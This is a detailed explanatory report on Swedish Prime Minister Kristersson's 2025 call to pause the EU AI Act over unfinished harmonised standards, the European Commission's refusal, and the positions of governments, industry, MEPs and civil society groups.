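# Swedish Prime Minister Kristersson's 2025 call to pause the EU AI Act and the European Commission's refusal

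## The AI Act's timetable and the missing standards

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages up to August 2027. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause because companies would soon have to follow rules whose technical standards were unfinished. On 4 July the European Commission, the EU's executive, ruled out a pause. In November it proposed delaying the rules for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the delay became law in 2026.

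Much of the dispute depends on what standards do in EU law and which of the Act's dates were tied to them.

### Risk levels and dates

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Some other systems have transparency requirements; chatbot providers, for example, must let users know they are dealing with a machine. Most systems have no requirements.

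A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, and the rules for these two groups had different starting dates. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and the marking of exams as examples. Annex I lists the EU's product safety laws, and the second group covers AI that serves as a safety component under one of them, for instance in robot-assisted surgery.

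General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can be used for many tasks. The Act covers them in a separate chapter, and their providers' duties depend on what the models can do.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they stood in June 2025:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; general provisions |
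| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models; national authorities and penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III; transparency rules; enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

When Kristersson spoke, the Act's bans already applied, the GPAI duties were about six weeks away, and the first high-risk duties were more than thirteen months away. Although the GPAI duties would begin in August 2025, the power to fine providers for breaching them would start later.

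All of these dates come from Article 113. Its original wording, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 113*, lists calendar dates and the chapters that apply from each. No clause makes any date depend on a standard being ready.

### From request to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have written broad "essential requirements" for products and left the engineering detail to standards bodies. The AI Act follows the same plan. Article 9, for example, requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level, but leaves open to whom it must be acceptable and who decides. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, a guide last updated in July 2025, use this example to explain that a standard could add a method for estimating the risk, a checklist of known hazards and a rule on whom to consult. They doubt that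 it could set numerical limits. Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have decades of test results, but AI has no such history and its uses vary too much.

The Commission starts the process for a harmonised standard with a formal request that sets out the subjects and a deadline. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that bring together the national standards institutes of 34 countries. They may refuse such requests but usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the committee's experts, who have to reach consensus. The national institutes comment on each complete draft, and if the comments are very negative, the committee may have to rewrite large parts of it. The draft then goes to a formal vote, and CEN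 and CENELEC publish it if it passes.

At that point the standard still has no special legal force. The Commission must first check it against the Act and then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only publication creates a "presumption of conformity", which means that if a company follows the standard, authorities and courts must assume its system meets the matching requirement.

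The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof. If a company follows the standard on risk management, an authority that disagrees with its idea of "acceptable" has to show that it is wrong, and the company no longer has to show that it is right. According to *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the requirement in question, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption about the quality of a company's training data.

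The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. Eight concern the system itself:

- risk management
- datasets
- logging
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity

The other two are the provider's quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider demonstrates that a system meets the requirements.

### Working without a standard

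Standards are voluntary, so a provider may instead work from the legal text, with the help of guides, lawyers or industry groups. When no standard exists, that is the only option. The provider must still manage risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and go through the conformity assessment, but it has to show for itself that each step satisfies the Act, with no presumption that it does.

International standards only partly fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, has existed since 2023, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions do not match the Act's and asked for a new standard.

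As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission issue "common specifications", official interim guidance for use until the standards are ready. Pouget and colleagues found no public sign, as of July 2025, that the Commission meant to use this power. In April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had told Euronews (2025) that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" if the standards came late.

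The Act's duties bind companies with or without standards, so the complaint that companies could not comply without them is, taken literally, wrong. A weaker version of the complaint is much more convincing. Without a standard, a company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and guessing costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one with its own compliance department. The EU's lawmakers later accepted something close to this. In the recitals of the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they wrote that late standards and late national authorities had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

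Companies also need time to prepare. A standard published a week before the duties start is of little use to a company that designed its product two years earlier. Pouget and colleagues put the ideal lead time at about a year, so the standards for the Annex III duties would ideally have been ready by the summer of 2025.

### The missed deadlines

Work on the standards began early. JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the final law appeared, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. That schedule would have given companies fifteen months with the finished texts, minus the time the Commission needed to check them. But starting early meant that the drafters were working from a proposal that Parliament and the member states were still rewriting, and the Commission later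 had to replace its request to fit the final text.

The delay was visible well before the deadline. In August 2024 the chair of JTC 21 expected the standards by the end of 2025. In September CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission, and by April 2025 they were telling a journalist that the work would "extend into 2026" (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The deadline passed two weeks later without consequence, because the request carries no penalty for lateness and stays in effect. According to mid-May press reports on an internal JTC 21 timeline, most of the standards would come shortly after 2 August 2026, once the Annex III duties had begun, and this first batch would cover only part of what the Act requires.

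The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), dated the same day as Kristersson's call, set a new deadline. It acknowledged the delays, called the subject "technically complex and novel", and asked for all the standards by 31 August 2025. That deadline seems unrealistic, since it left ten weeks for work that the drafters had publicly scheduled for 2026. The most likely explanation is that the date had been chosen earlier. Kroet had already given August 2025 as the schedule in April, so the decision may have been in preparation for months and become outdated before it was adopted.

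CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too. Their slides for a working party of national officials, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), date from that September and give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision. They projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. (The first one came out that October.)

CEN and CENELEC attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the slowness of consensus and the number of experts who had joined without ever having drafted a standard. Standards for the EU's rules on medical devices and radio equipment also came late. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who was looking into the transparency of the process, that standardisation is a private activity and that it has no power to interfere in the technical content. It can send observers, refuse to cite a text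 that falls short, and comment on drafts, as about a dozen officials did in a full review in February 2025. The lawmakers had in effect written fixed dates into the Act while leaving much of the preparation to volunteers they could not hurry.

### The other late document

The code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models was also late, and people often confused it with the missing standards. The code is a voluntary document that helps providers of these models show that they meet their duties under the Act. It was due on 2 May 2025 and came out in July.

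The code and the standards were both late but have little else in common. CEN and CENELEC had no part in the code, which does not cover CV-sorting software or surgical robots, and following it brings no presumption of conformity. The standards request concerns only high-risk systems. Law firm commentary at the time nonetheless blurred the two. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025) treats both delays as parts of one problem of missing guidance. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025), published a month later, describes a possible postponement that would apply if tools "such as the GPAI Code of Practice" were not ready, and does not mention the high-risk standards.

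The late code was a reason to worry about 2 August 2025, and the late standards were a reason to worry about August 2026 and August 2027. Missing standards were therefore a much stronger reason to pause the high-risk duties than the GPAI duties. GPAI providers had no harmonised standards either. The Act allows for them, but the Commission had never asked for any and still had not by October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

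### Who can move a date

The dates are in the Act itself, so only another law can change them. The preamble in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) shows that the Act was adopted on a proposal from the Commission, under the ordinary legislative procedure. An amendment follows the same procedure. The Commission proposes it, and then both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must adopt it. Until they do, the existing dates apply, regardless of any announcement.

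A prime minister has no formal role in this procedure. Kristersson sat in the European Council, the meeting of heads of state or government, which sets the EU's political direction but passes no laws. He could press the Commission to act, and his ministers could vote on any proposal it made. The Commission's answer carried unusual weight because Parliament and the member states' ministers could not vote on a delay unless the Commission proposed one. Both then had to approve it before the original date arrived.

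The EU had just shown that it could postpone legal duties quickly. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a "stop the clock" law on sustainability reporting, which postponed duties already enacted while negotiations over their content continued. Parliament and the Council had adopted it by mid-April. On 3 June, *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was considering the same approach for the AI Act.

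## What Kristersson said in June 2025, and who else wanted a delay

Kristersson had already criticised EU rules on AI in public at the Techarena conference in Stockholm on 20 February 2025. He complained that the American and Chinese economies had grown far faster than Europe's for twenty years, and said that unless that changed, Europe would become "some kind of a museum". Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI* (2025) presents the speech as a call to soften the EU's strict curbs on AI. His argument was broader than the one he made in June, because it was about regulation and growth in general and would have applied equally to an AI Act with all its standards finished.

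### Two paragraphs in a long briefing

Before each European Council summit, the Swedish prime minister consults the EU committee of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. Kristersson met the committee on 23 June, three days before the summit. The transcript, *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), deals mostly with Ukraine, Gaza, the American strikes on Iran, defence and migration. The AI Act comes up under competitiveness, shortly after a complaint about sustainability reporting.

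Kristersson cited the Act as an example of confusing EU rules because it was to take effect without common standards. He said the obvious risk was that Europe would keep falling behind technologically and that new products and applications would not reach the European market, which would hold back business, innovation and investment. He said he would raise this at the summit. Sweden had a dynamic tech scene with very large investments under way, he added, but Swedish companies would suffer too if Europe as a whole fell behind.

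Kristersson did not name a company, product or date, and he didn't ask the Commission to do anything. He was also imprecise about the law, since the Act was already in force and he did not say which of the remaining duties he wanted to pause.

Nobody on the committee took up the point. Matilda Ernkrans of the Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, attacked the EU's simplification programme as uncoordinated and a danger to the environment and worker protection, but did not mention AI. Members from the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats welcomed simpler rules in general terms. In a later reply, Kristersson said that yet another regulation could not be the answer to every European question, but did not mention the Act.

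At the end, the chair found support for the government's position, though the Left Party dissented on international law and asylum. Kristersson therefore had the committee's backing to raise the missing standards in Brussels, but the committee had not discussed a pause to the AI Act. The word "pause" appears in the transcript only in reference to the EU's association agreement with Israel.

### From "confusing" to "pause"

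The word "pause" came from the press, in Haeck's (2025) Politico article *Swedish PM calls for a pause of the EU’s AI rules*, published the same day. Two days later, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, Kristersson's office confirmed that he would raise pausing the Act's implementation at the summit, and a spokesperson confirmed the remark about "confusing" rules. Privacy Daily also described him as the first head of government to call for a pause. The description is fair, though it relies on his office's confirmation and not on anything he told the committee.

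Sweden's EU minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, reported back to the committee on 30 June. In the transcript, the Riksdag's *Återrapport från möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), she opens with Ukraine, the Middle East, defence and the EU's role in the world, the subjects that had dominated the summit. She mentions AI only when answering questions, saying that the prime minister had also raised the AI rules and the need for common standards.

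Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, whose Centre Party had voted against the AI Act, then asked directly how the government was pursuing a pause. Rosencrantz replied that companies had to know which standards to follow, so the prime minister had said, including to the other leaders, that standards must be in place before Sweden pushed for full implementation. She expected the discussion to continue. She did not use the word "pause" for the AI Act or say how long a delay should last.

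"Standards first" is still a demand for delay. The delay could last longer than a fixed pause, because the duties would wait until the standards were ready, even if that took another three years.

In its conclusions of 26 June, the European Council (2025) mentions neither the AI Act nor artificial intelligence, although Thand Ringqvist had also said that the summit's conclusions called the Act an important milestone. In the nearest passage, on simplification, the Council urges lawmakers to agree quickly on the packages already before them and asks for simple rules "without undermining predictability, policy goals and high standards". Both sides of the dispute could have quoted it. Kristersson had told the committee that Sweden had secured a place on the agenda for organised crime and clear wording on it in the text, and the conclusions devote a whole chapter to internal security. The AI Act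 was evidently a much lower Swedish priority at that summit.

In July, Kristersson wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask for a grace period for the AI Act as part of a coming package of changes to digital laws. He also asked for action on overlapping rules and a reform of the telecoms sector. The letter became public only in September, through MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). In his remarks to the committee, Kristersson had not specified which legislation should include the delay.

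The Government of Sweden later maintained this position in *Sweden's AI strategy*, which says that Sweden works to ensure that new AI legislation "is not introduced until the right standards are in place" and that Swedish proposals influenced the simplification package of late 2025. Some influence is plausible, but other governments had discussed a delay before Kristersson spoke, and the Commission was reportedly considering one by 3 June. Kristersson was still prime minister on 23 June 2026, when he reported on another summit less than three months before Sweden's general election (Riksdag, 2026).

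### Poland's conditions

Poland, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025, had brought the idea to the EU's ministers. It wrote a paper for a meeting of telecoms ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One of many suggestions in its table is to reuse the "stop the clock" method from the sustainability law to postpone the dates of laws whose compliance tools, such as standards, are not available. The table lists the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, as examples.

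Bertuzzi had reported this as a Polish proposal, but the paper presents the table as a summary of ideas that stakeholders had repeatedly raised, "offered for further analysis". The idea probably came from business, since the consultation behind the paper included a round table in April with the Commission and thirteen industry associations, among them BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

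Poland went further at the meeting, where Dariusz Standerski, its deputy minister for digital affairs, promoted a stop-the-clock mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. On the sidelines, he told Politico that a delay "could be reasonable" while the specifics were still unknown, PYMNTS reported, but he wanted a plan to go with it.

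Five days later, he told Bertuzzi (2025) in an interview for *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools were finished. These included both the high-risk standards and the code of practice for GPAI models, and he said the GPAI rules should also wait if the code was late. The Commission's internal discussions at that point covered only the high-risk duties, so Poland was asking for a broader delay.

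Standerski recognised that an amendment was unlikely to come in time for the GPAI duties, which would start on 2 August, because the Commission did not expect to propose one before the last quarter of the year. He suggested an informal understanding in the meantime, under which the Commission would not take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the rules. This would have helped governments more than companies, because an EU regulation binds companies directly. GPAI providers would have had the same duties in August whatever the Commission had agreed with the member states.

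He also acknowledged a risk in his proposal. If the rules start only once the standards exist, companies that dislike the rules have a reason to slow down the standards, which their own experts help write. Some people had told him that a conditional date would mean the rules never applied. Others expected a fixed delay of, say, six months to change nothing because the standards would still be missing. He did not settle the matter in the interview and called for long discussions. The Government of Poland's *Poland’s non-paper on the simplification and revision of the EU legislation*, written later, after the country's presidency had ended, requests a postponement of only the high-risk provisions and leaves out GPAI.

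### Czechia, Germany and Spain

Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that, at the same June meeting, Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, suggested a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, including the GPAI duties. He argued that the requirements were so extensive and complex that more time would be needed even if the standards were ready. Germany was also open to later deadlines.

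Spain's position on a delay was less clear. Its digital minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but did not want it mistaken for deregulation, and he noted that companies could already get help from regulatory sandboxes, where they test systems under supervision. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said. He may have been supporting a link between the duties and the standards, or politely rejecting a delay.

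Kristersson's position was closest to Poland's, since both made the rules conditional on the tools needed to comply with them. Standerski had thought harder about what such a condition could do, and he said which rules it covered.

### Pressure from the United States

It is plausible that Washington also pushed for a delay, but the evidence is thin. In *Don't abandon our values*, Kai Zenner, who works for a German MEP, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who works for the company Resaro, write that the Commission was reportedly considering a pause for several reasons, including "direct requests from the U.S. government". Both opposed the pause, and they were passing on reports without describing any particular request.

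On the day of the Luxembourg meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) said that the US Chamber of Commerce, a private business lobby, strongly supported a delay. They called the Act's language overly broad and its obligations unclear, but a later starting date would not change the text they objected to.

Nothing in the Swedish transcripts connects Kristersson's complaint with American pressure. On 23 June he spoke at length about the United States, mostly in relation to Iran, Ukraine and trade, but never the AI Act.

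### What the companies asked for

CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American lobby group whose members include Google and Meta. Andrews reported that on 5 June it told the Commission that the August date for the GPAI rules left too little time, because the code of practice and other guidance were missing. Later that month it took its case to the heads of government. In InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*, CCIA Europe's senior vice president Daniel Friedlaender argues for a pause because critical parts of the Act were missing "just weeks before rules kick in". He was talking about GPAI models, since only the August 2025 rules were weeks away. The same article cites Kristersson in support of a pause.

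Kristersson's call encouraged others. After he made it, Johannes Schildt, a co-founder of the Swedish online healthcare company Kry, began drafting a letter from start-ups.

The best-known appeal was an open letter of 3 July. In it, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules threatened the EU's competitiveness in AI. Veth notes that their request covered both the GPAI and high-risk duties.

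Press accounts disagree about who signed. TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* refers to more than 45 European companies "including Google owner Alphabet and Meta", neither of which is European. Agence Europe describes the signatories as heads of European companies, which fits the letter better. Some reporters most likely confused the letter with the campaign by CCIA Europe, to which both companies belong. The difference matters because American model providers and European manufacturers had different reasons for wanting a delay. Manufacturers that build AI into machinery or medical devices were waiting for the standards, while Google and Meta were more immediately concerned with the GPAI rules, which were a month away.

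### How much delay the missing standards could justify

By early July, most of those asking for a delay could point to a missing document. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) lists the late code of practice and the unpublished technical standards as separate problems, and each is a reason for a different delay.

There is a good case for delaying the high-risk duties under Annex III. If most of the standards arrived shortly after 2 August 2026 and companies then had the year of preparation that Pouget and colleagues consider ideal, the duties could reasonably start in the second half of 2027, a little over a year late. The duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I were not due until August 2027, so the same reasoning supports delaying them by a few months at most.

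Two years was therefore longer than the known delays required, especially for products. The strongest argument for the longer period is that the standards might be late again. A company planning a product in 2025 might prefer a later date it could trust to an earlier one that lawmakers would have to move again.

Kristersson's formula amounts to a delay with no end date, which is harder to defend. It spares companies from having to comply before the standards exist, but it also leaves them unable to plan and gives opponents of the Act a reason to drag out the drafting. The fixed dates had not produced the standards on time either. A better arrangement would start the duties when the standards are ready, or on a fixed final date if they are not, so that nobody could gain an indefinite exemption by working slowly.

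For GPAI models, only the late code of practice could justify a delay. The original schedule gave providers three months between the code and the duties. The code came out on 10 July, so restoring those three months would have moved the duties to about 10 October. The Commission and the member states also still had to assess the code before it counted as a recognised way to comply, and changes at that stage could have pushed the assessment past 2 August. That might justify a few more months, but far less than the two years that Czechia and the chief executives wanted. The Commission also already could not fine providers until August 2026.

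There was also too little time to change the law. The chief executives published their letter thirty days before the GPAI duties began. Even the sustainability delay had taken about seven weeks, and the Commission had not yet proposed any change to the AI Act.

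## The Commission's refusal and the opponents of delay

In late May 2025, the European Commission was publicly open to a delay, but by early July it had flatly refused one. Its actual position probably changed much less, because the refusal was narrower than it sounded.

### From "all options" to "no pause"

On 26 May, Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that all options were open for the omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the Commission planned for later in the year. The GPAI duties were still due to start on 2 August.

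Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went a little further at the Luxembourg ministers' meeting on 6 June. If standards and guidelines were late, she said, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She did not say which parts or for how long, and heise online's *AI Regulation* describes her as avoiding a clear commitment. But Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that she also said standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules took effect. Kristersson made much the same complaint to the Riksdag committee seventeen days later.

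Commission spokespeople kept to the "all options" line during June. On 16 June, Gülen's *Why the EU’s landmark AI Act might not go as planned* (2025) quoted one of them, Thomas Regnier, as saying that "all options remain open for consideration". In an interview with Politico around 1 July, Virkkunen promised a decision on the high-risk rules by the end of August. The decision would depend on whether the standards were finished, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

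The European Commission refused on 4 July, the day after the chief executives published their letter. According to the transcript of its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a Bloomberg reporter asked when the Commission would say yes or no to the calls from businesses and "a few member countries". "There is no stop the clock," Regnier answered. "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Nobody mentioned Sweden or Kristersson.

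He explained that the deadlines were law, adopted by Parliament and the member states, and that the Commission's job was to enforce them. "There's very little we can do about it," he said.

He then listed what the Commission could still do. It would present the code of practice for GPAI models within days and was willing to discuss when the code would start, with the end of the year under consideration. It could also look at administrative burdens in the omnibus, and it would help companies through an AI service desk. When the Bloomberg reporter asked what a later start for the code meant, Regnier explained that the code was voluntary and that signatories could discuss the date from which they would commit to it. A later start would not have delayed the legal duties, so a provider that committed to the code in December would still have had to comply with the Act from August.

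Another reporter then asked about Virkkunen's interview, in which she had said that the standards would be ready in August, that the Commission would decide on a stop-the-clock that month, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were finished. The reporter pointed out that the standards were not due until the summer of 2026 and asked whether her other two statements still stood. Regnier said he would "of course confirm" what she had said, but that the Commission did not write the standards and they would be ready when they were ready. Asked again whether the decision would come in August, he replied only that if she said the standards would be ready the following month, "we'll take it from there".

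He did not withdraw the promise of a decision, so a few minutes after he ruled out a pause, the Commission was still due to decide on one. Virkkunen's August date for the standards probably came from the Commission's decision of 23 June, which set 31 August as the deadline. Her idea of a year to comply mattered more because, with the standards due in the summer of 2026, it already implied a delay of about a year.

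### What the legal argument left open

Regnier was right that the Commission cannot suspend a law, but that does not explain why it would not ask Parliament and the Council to change the dates. It had proposed such an amendment in February for the sustainability rules, whose deadlines were also set in law.

Lack of time was a better reason to refuse a delay of the GPAI duties than the one he gave. Two weeks earlier, Foster (2025), an adviser at the consultancy Kreab, had pointed out in *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back* that a delay would need a fast-tracked law before Parliament's summer recess. Foster saw some merit in the idea but thought the EU should have decided on it by early 2025. The high-risk duties under Annex III were still thirteen months away, which left ample time to propose and pass a short law. Refusing to delay those duties was therefore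 a choice, and the Commission could reverse it later without contradicting its legal argument.

The GPAI rules did, however, have a grace period of sorts. Regnier himself told Kroet (2025), for *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, that enforcement would begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

Regulators can also be lenient without any change in the law. Eduardo Ustaran of the law firm Hogan Lovells reminded Andrews of the two "Schrems" judgments, in which the EU's Court of Justice invalidated arrangements for sending personal data abroad. Data protection authorities gave companies time to adjust rather than pursuing them immediately. The Commission could not have promised similar leniency for high-risk AI systems, because national authorities enforce most of the rules for them.

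*Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025), a Reuters report, presented the refusal as a plain dismissal of the pressure for a pause. Agence Europe instead wrote that the Commission was not open to a "generalised" grace period "at this stage", which was closer to what Regnier had left open. The content of the high-risk rules was also under review. According to Pinsent Masons, a consultation running until 18 July mentioned possible changes to how the Act classifies high-risk systems and to the duties attached to them.

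Disagreement within the Commission may explain why Virkkunen promised a decision and Regnier announced a refusal in the same week. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews in June that the Commission was "heavily divided", with "different camps" fighting each other and officials telling the press different things.

### Few outright opponents in Parliament

Any delay would also need the European Parliament's approval. Most MEPs who spoke publicly about it that summer were neither firmly for nor firmly against it.

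Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, was the clearest opponent. She cited an estimate that only 13 percent of European companies were using AI properly, Gülen reported, and argued that enforcing the Act would encourage more to adopt it because they could trust that the systems on the market were safe and worked. She also objected to giving in to the Trump administration, which had used its April feedback to the Commission to request a delay. Her argument about adoption directly counters Kristersson's warning that the Act would keep products out of Europe. Neither offered evidence of how the rules would affect the number of companies using AI.

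Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from Kristersson's Moderate Party, said that if the standards were not ready in time, "we should stop the clock for certain parts of the ...", according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* Her proposal was more precise than the prime minister's because it limited the delay to parts of the Act.

Two other lawmakers worried mainly about the length of a delay. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, thought a short delay might help the EU to "get our act together" but warned that too long a delay, or constant revision of the law, would leave companies without legal certainty (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*). Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, wanted Virkkunen to say what she intended to postpone and for how long.

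At a conference covered in *Navigate 2025* (Duball, 2025), McNamara said that companies "need time and need to know what it is they have to adhere to". He accepted a delay, but said that after a certain point it would deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work". His main concern was the late code of practice, so he had less reason to accept a delay to the GPAI rules once the code appeared. He and Kokalari later jointly led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, according to European Parliament Research.

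Zenner warned against treating a few vocal members as the voice of the whole Parliament. He recalled that Voss and others had said during the negotiations on the Act that its deadlines were too short for the technical standards. Even so, he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to look as if it gave up its plans at the first opposition. In their article, Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben accepted that "a few more months" for the high-risk duties might be imperative, but called a long suspension a major strategic error. Hallensleben was giving a personal view, but he also chaired JTC 21, the committee whose work was late.

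### The letter of 9 July and the blame for the late standards

Civil society groups were much firmer in opposing any delay or reopening of the Act. Five days after the refusal, 43 organisations and nine individual experts sent EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) to Virkkunen and two other commissioners. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and the other signatories included Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Regnier's answer had not reassured them, because the omnibus was still coming.

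The opponents mainly feared that a delay would lead to cuts. They believed the EU's first omnibus, on sustainability, had gone far beyond its original aims and diluted the rules. The European Ombudsman had opened an inquiry into how the Commission had prepared it. The opponents therefore worried that even "targeted changes" to the AI Act could weaken it, and they asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any proposal. Their fear was reasonable, since the chief executives had said openly that they wanted a two-year delay partly to allow "further simplification of the new rules".

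They also argued in the letter that companies were asking for a delay because the standards were late, although industry was itself "mainly responsible for delaying this process". If that was true, the case for a pause would be much weaker, since companies would be asking for relief from a problem they had caused.

The letter does not prove that industry delayed the standards. It refers to criticism of industry's influence over them, including research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. But companies that dominated the drafting could just as well have used their position to finish a weak standard quickly.

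Better evidence came in September from ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standardisation and takes part in the work on AI standards. In its reply to the Commission's consultation on the omnibus, ANEC acknowledged that the subject was technically complex but complained of "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them, and of an inefficient management system. It did not say who was responsible for the obfuscation. ANEC had signed the July letter, so it was not neutral, but it had observed the drafting from inside for two years.

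CEN and CENELEC did not answer the accusation in their September slides for national officials, published by the Council of the EU, but stressed that consumers, researchers and NGOs also take part. Standards bodies have offered a different explanation for late harmonised standards in general. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, on the website of Spain's standards body UNE, cites unrealistic starting dates in laws, slow standardisation requests and the Commission's final checks. The statement isn't about AI, but its first two causes fit the AI Act, which had fixed dates and a standardisation request that the Commission had to replace. The final checks cannot explain the delay in 2025, because no AI standard had reached them.

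The Commission had some responsibility too. Regnier's remark that it did not write the standards was correct but incomplete. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had told a complainant that it was much more involved in AI standardisation than in other such work, and the September slides describe its AI Office as active in the working groups. Several parties probably caused the delay, and the evidence does not show that it was "mainly" industry.

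Whoever was to blame, a delay tied to late standards would reward lateness, the risk that Standerski had acknowledged in June.

ANEC objected that standards are voluntary tools and so "not a precondition for legal obligations". It said consumers' rights far outweighed "any inconvenience" of working without standards.

### Whether the debate itself caused delay

Some critics thought that merely discussing a delay did harm. Virkkunen made this argument herself on 6 June, in the same speech in which she refused to rule out a delay. She told the ministers that the debate had "already created much uncertainty" and that companies had become less willing to engage with the process. Foster likewise thought that suggesting a delay so late had confused companies preparing for August.

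A company that expects the deadline to move has a reason to postpone spending on compliance. If the deadline then stays, the company has lost months of preparation, and if it moves, competitors that prepared on time have spent money early. Tomasz Snażyk, the head of the business group AI Chamber, told the EU to choose between imposing the rules and stopping the clock. By 6 August companies were in "regulatory limbo", as Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, and opponents of the rules had more room to lobby for changes.

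Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would supervise the Act, but almost none had done so, according to EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) of 23 September, which 31 organisations signed. The organisations argued that the Commission's discussions of a stop-the-clock would "fuel hesitation among national governments", as MLex put it in *Civil society organizations urge swift implementation of EU AI Act* (2025). The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, another rights group, called this a "vicious circle". They were partly right, since by September the missing authorities were one reason the Commission postponed its decision on a pause, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*.

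It is harder to say how much delay the debate caused. Virkkunen gave no figures, and governments often miss EU deadlines without such encouragement. The standards were behind schedule long before anyone in the Commission publicly considered a pause. Roccia pointed out in *A view from Brussels* that many companies were building AI governance programmes because their business required them.

The argument also supports an early decision to delay as much as a firm refusal, since companies would have known which date to plan for in either case. In July the Commission instead ruled out a pause but left the decision on one open, which prolonged the uncertainty through the summer.

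### What held in August and what slipped

The Commission kept to its refusal to delay the GPAI rules. It published the code of practice on 10 July, within weeks of the calls for a pause, which removed the strongest reason for delay. The duties applied from 2 August, as the Act required. McNamara and Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who chaired the working group with him, welcomed the code as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. By mid-September most major developers had signed it.

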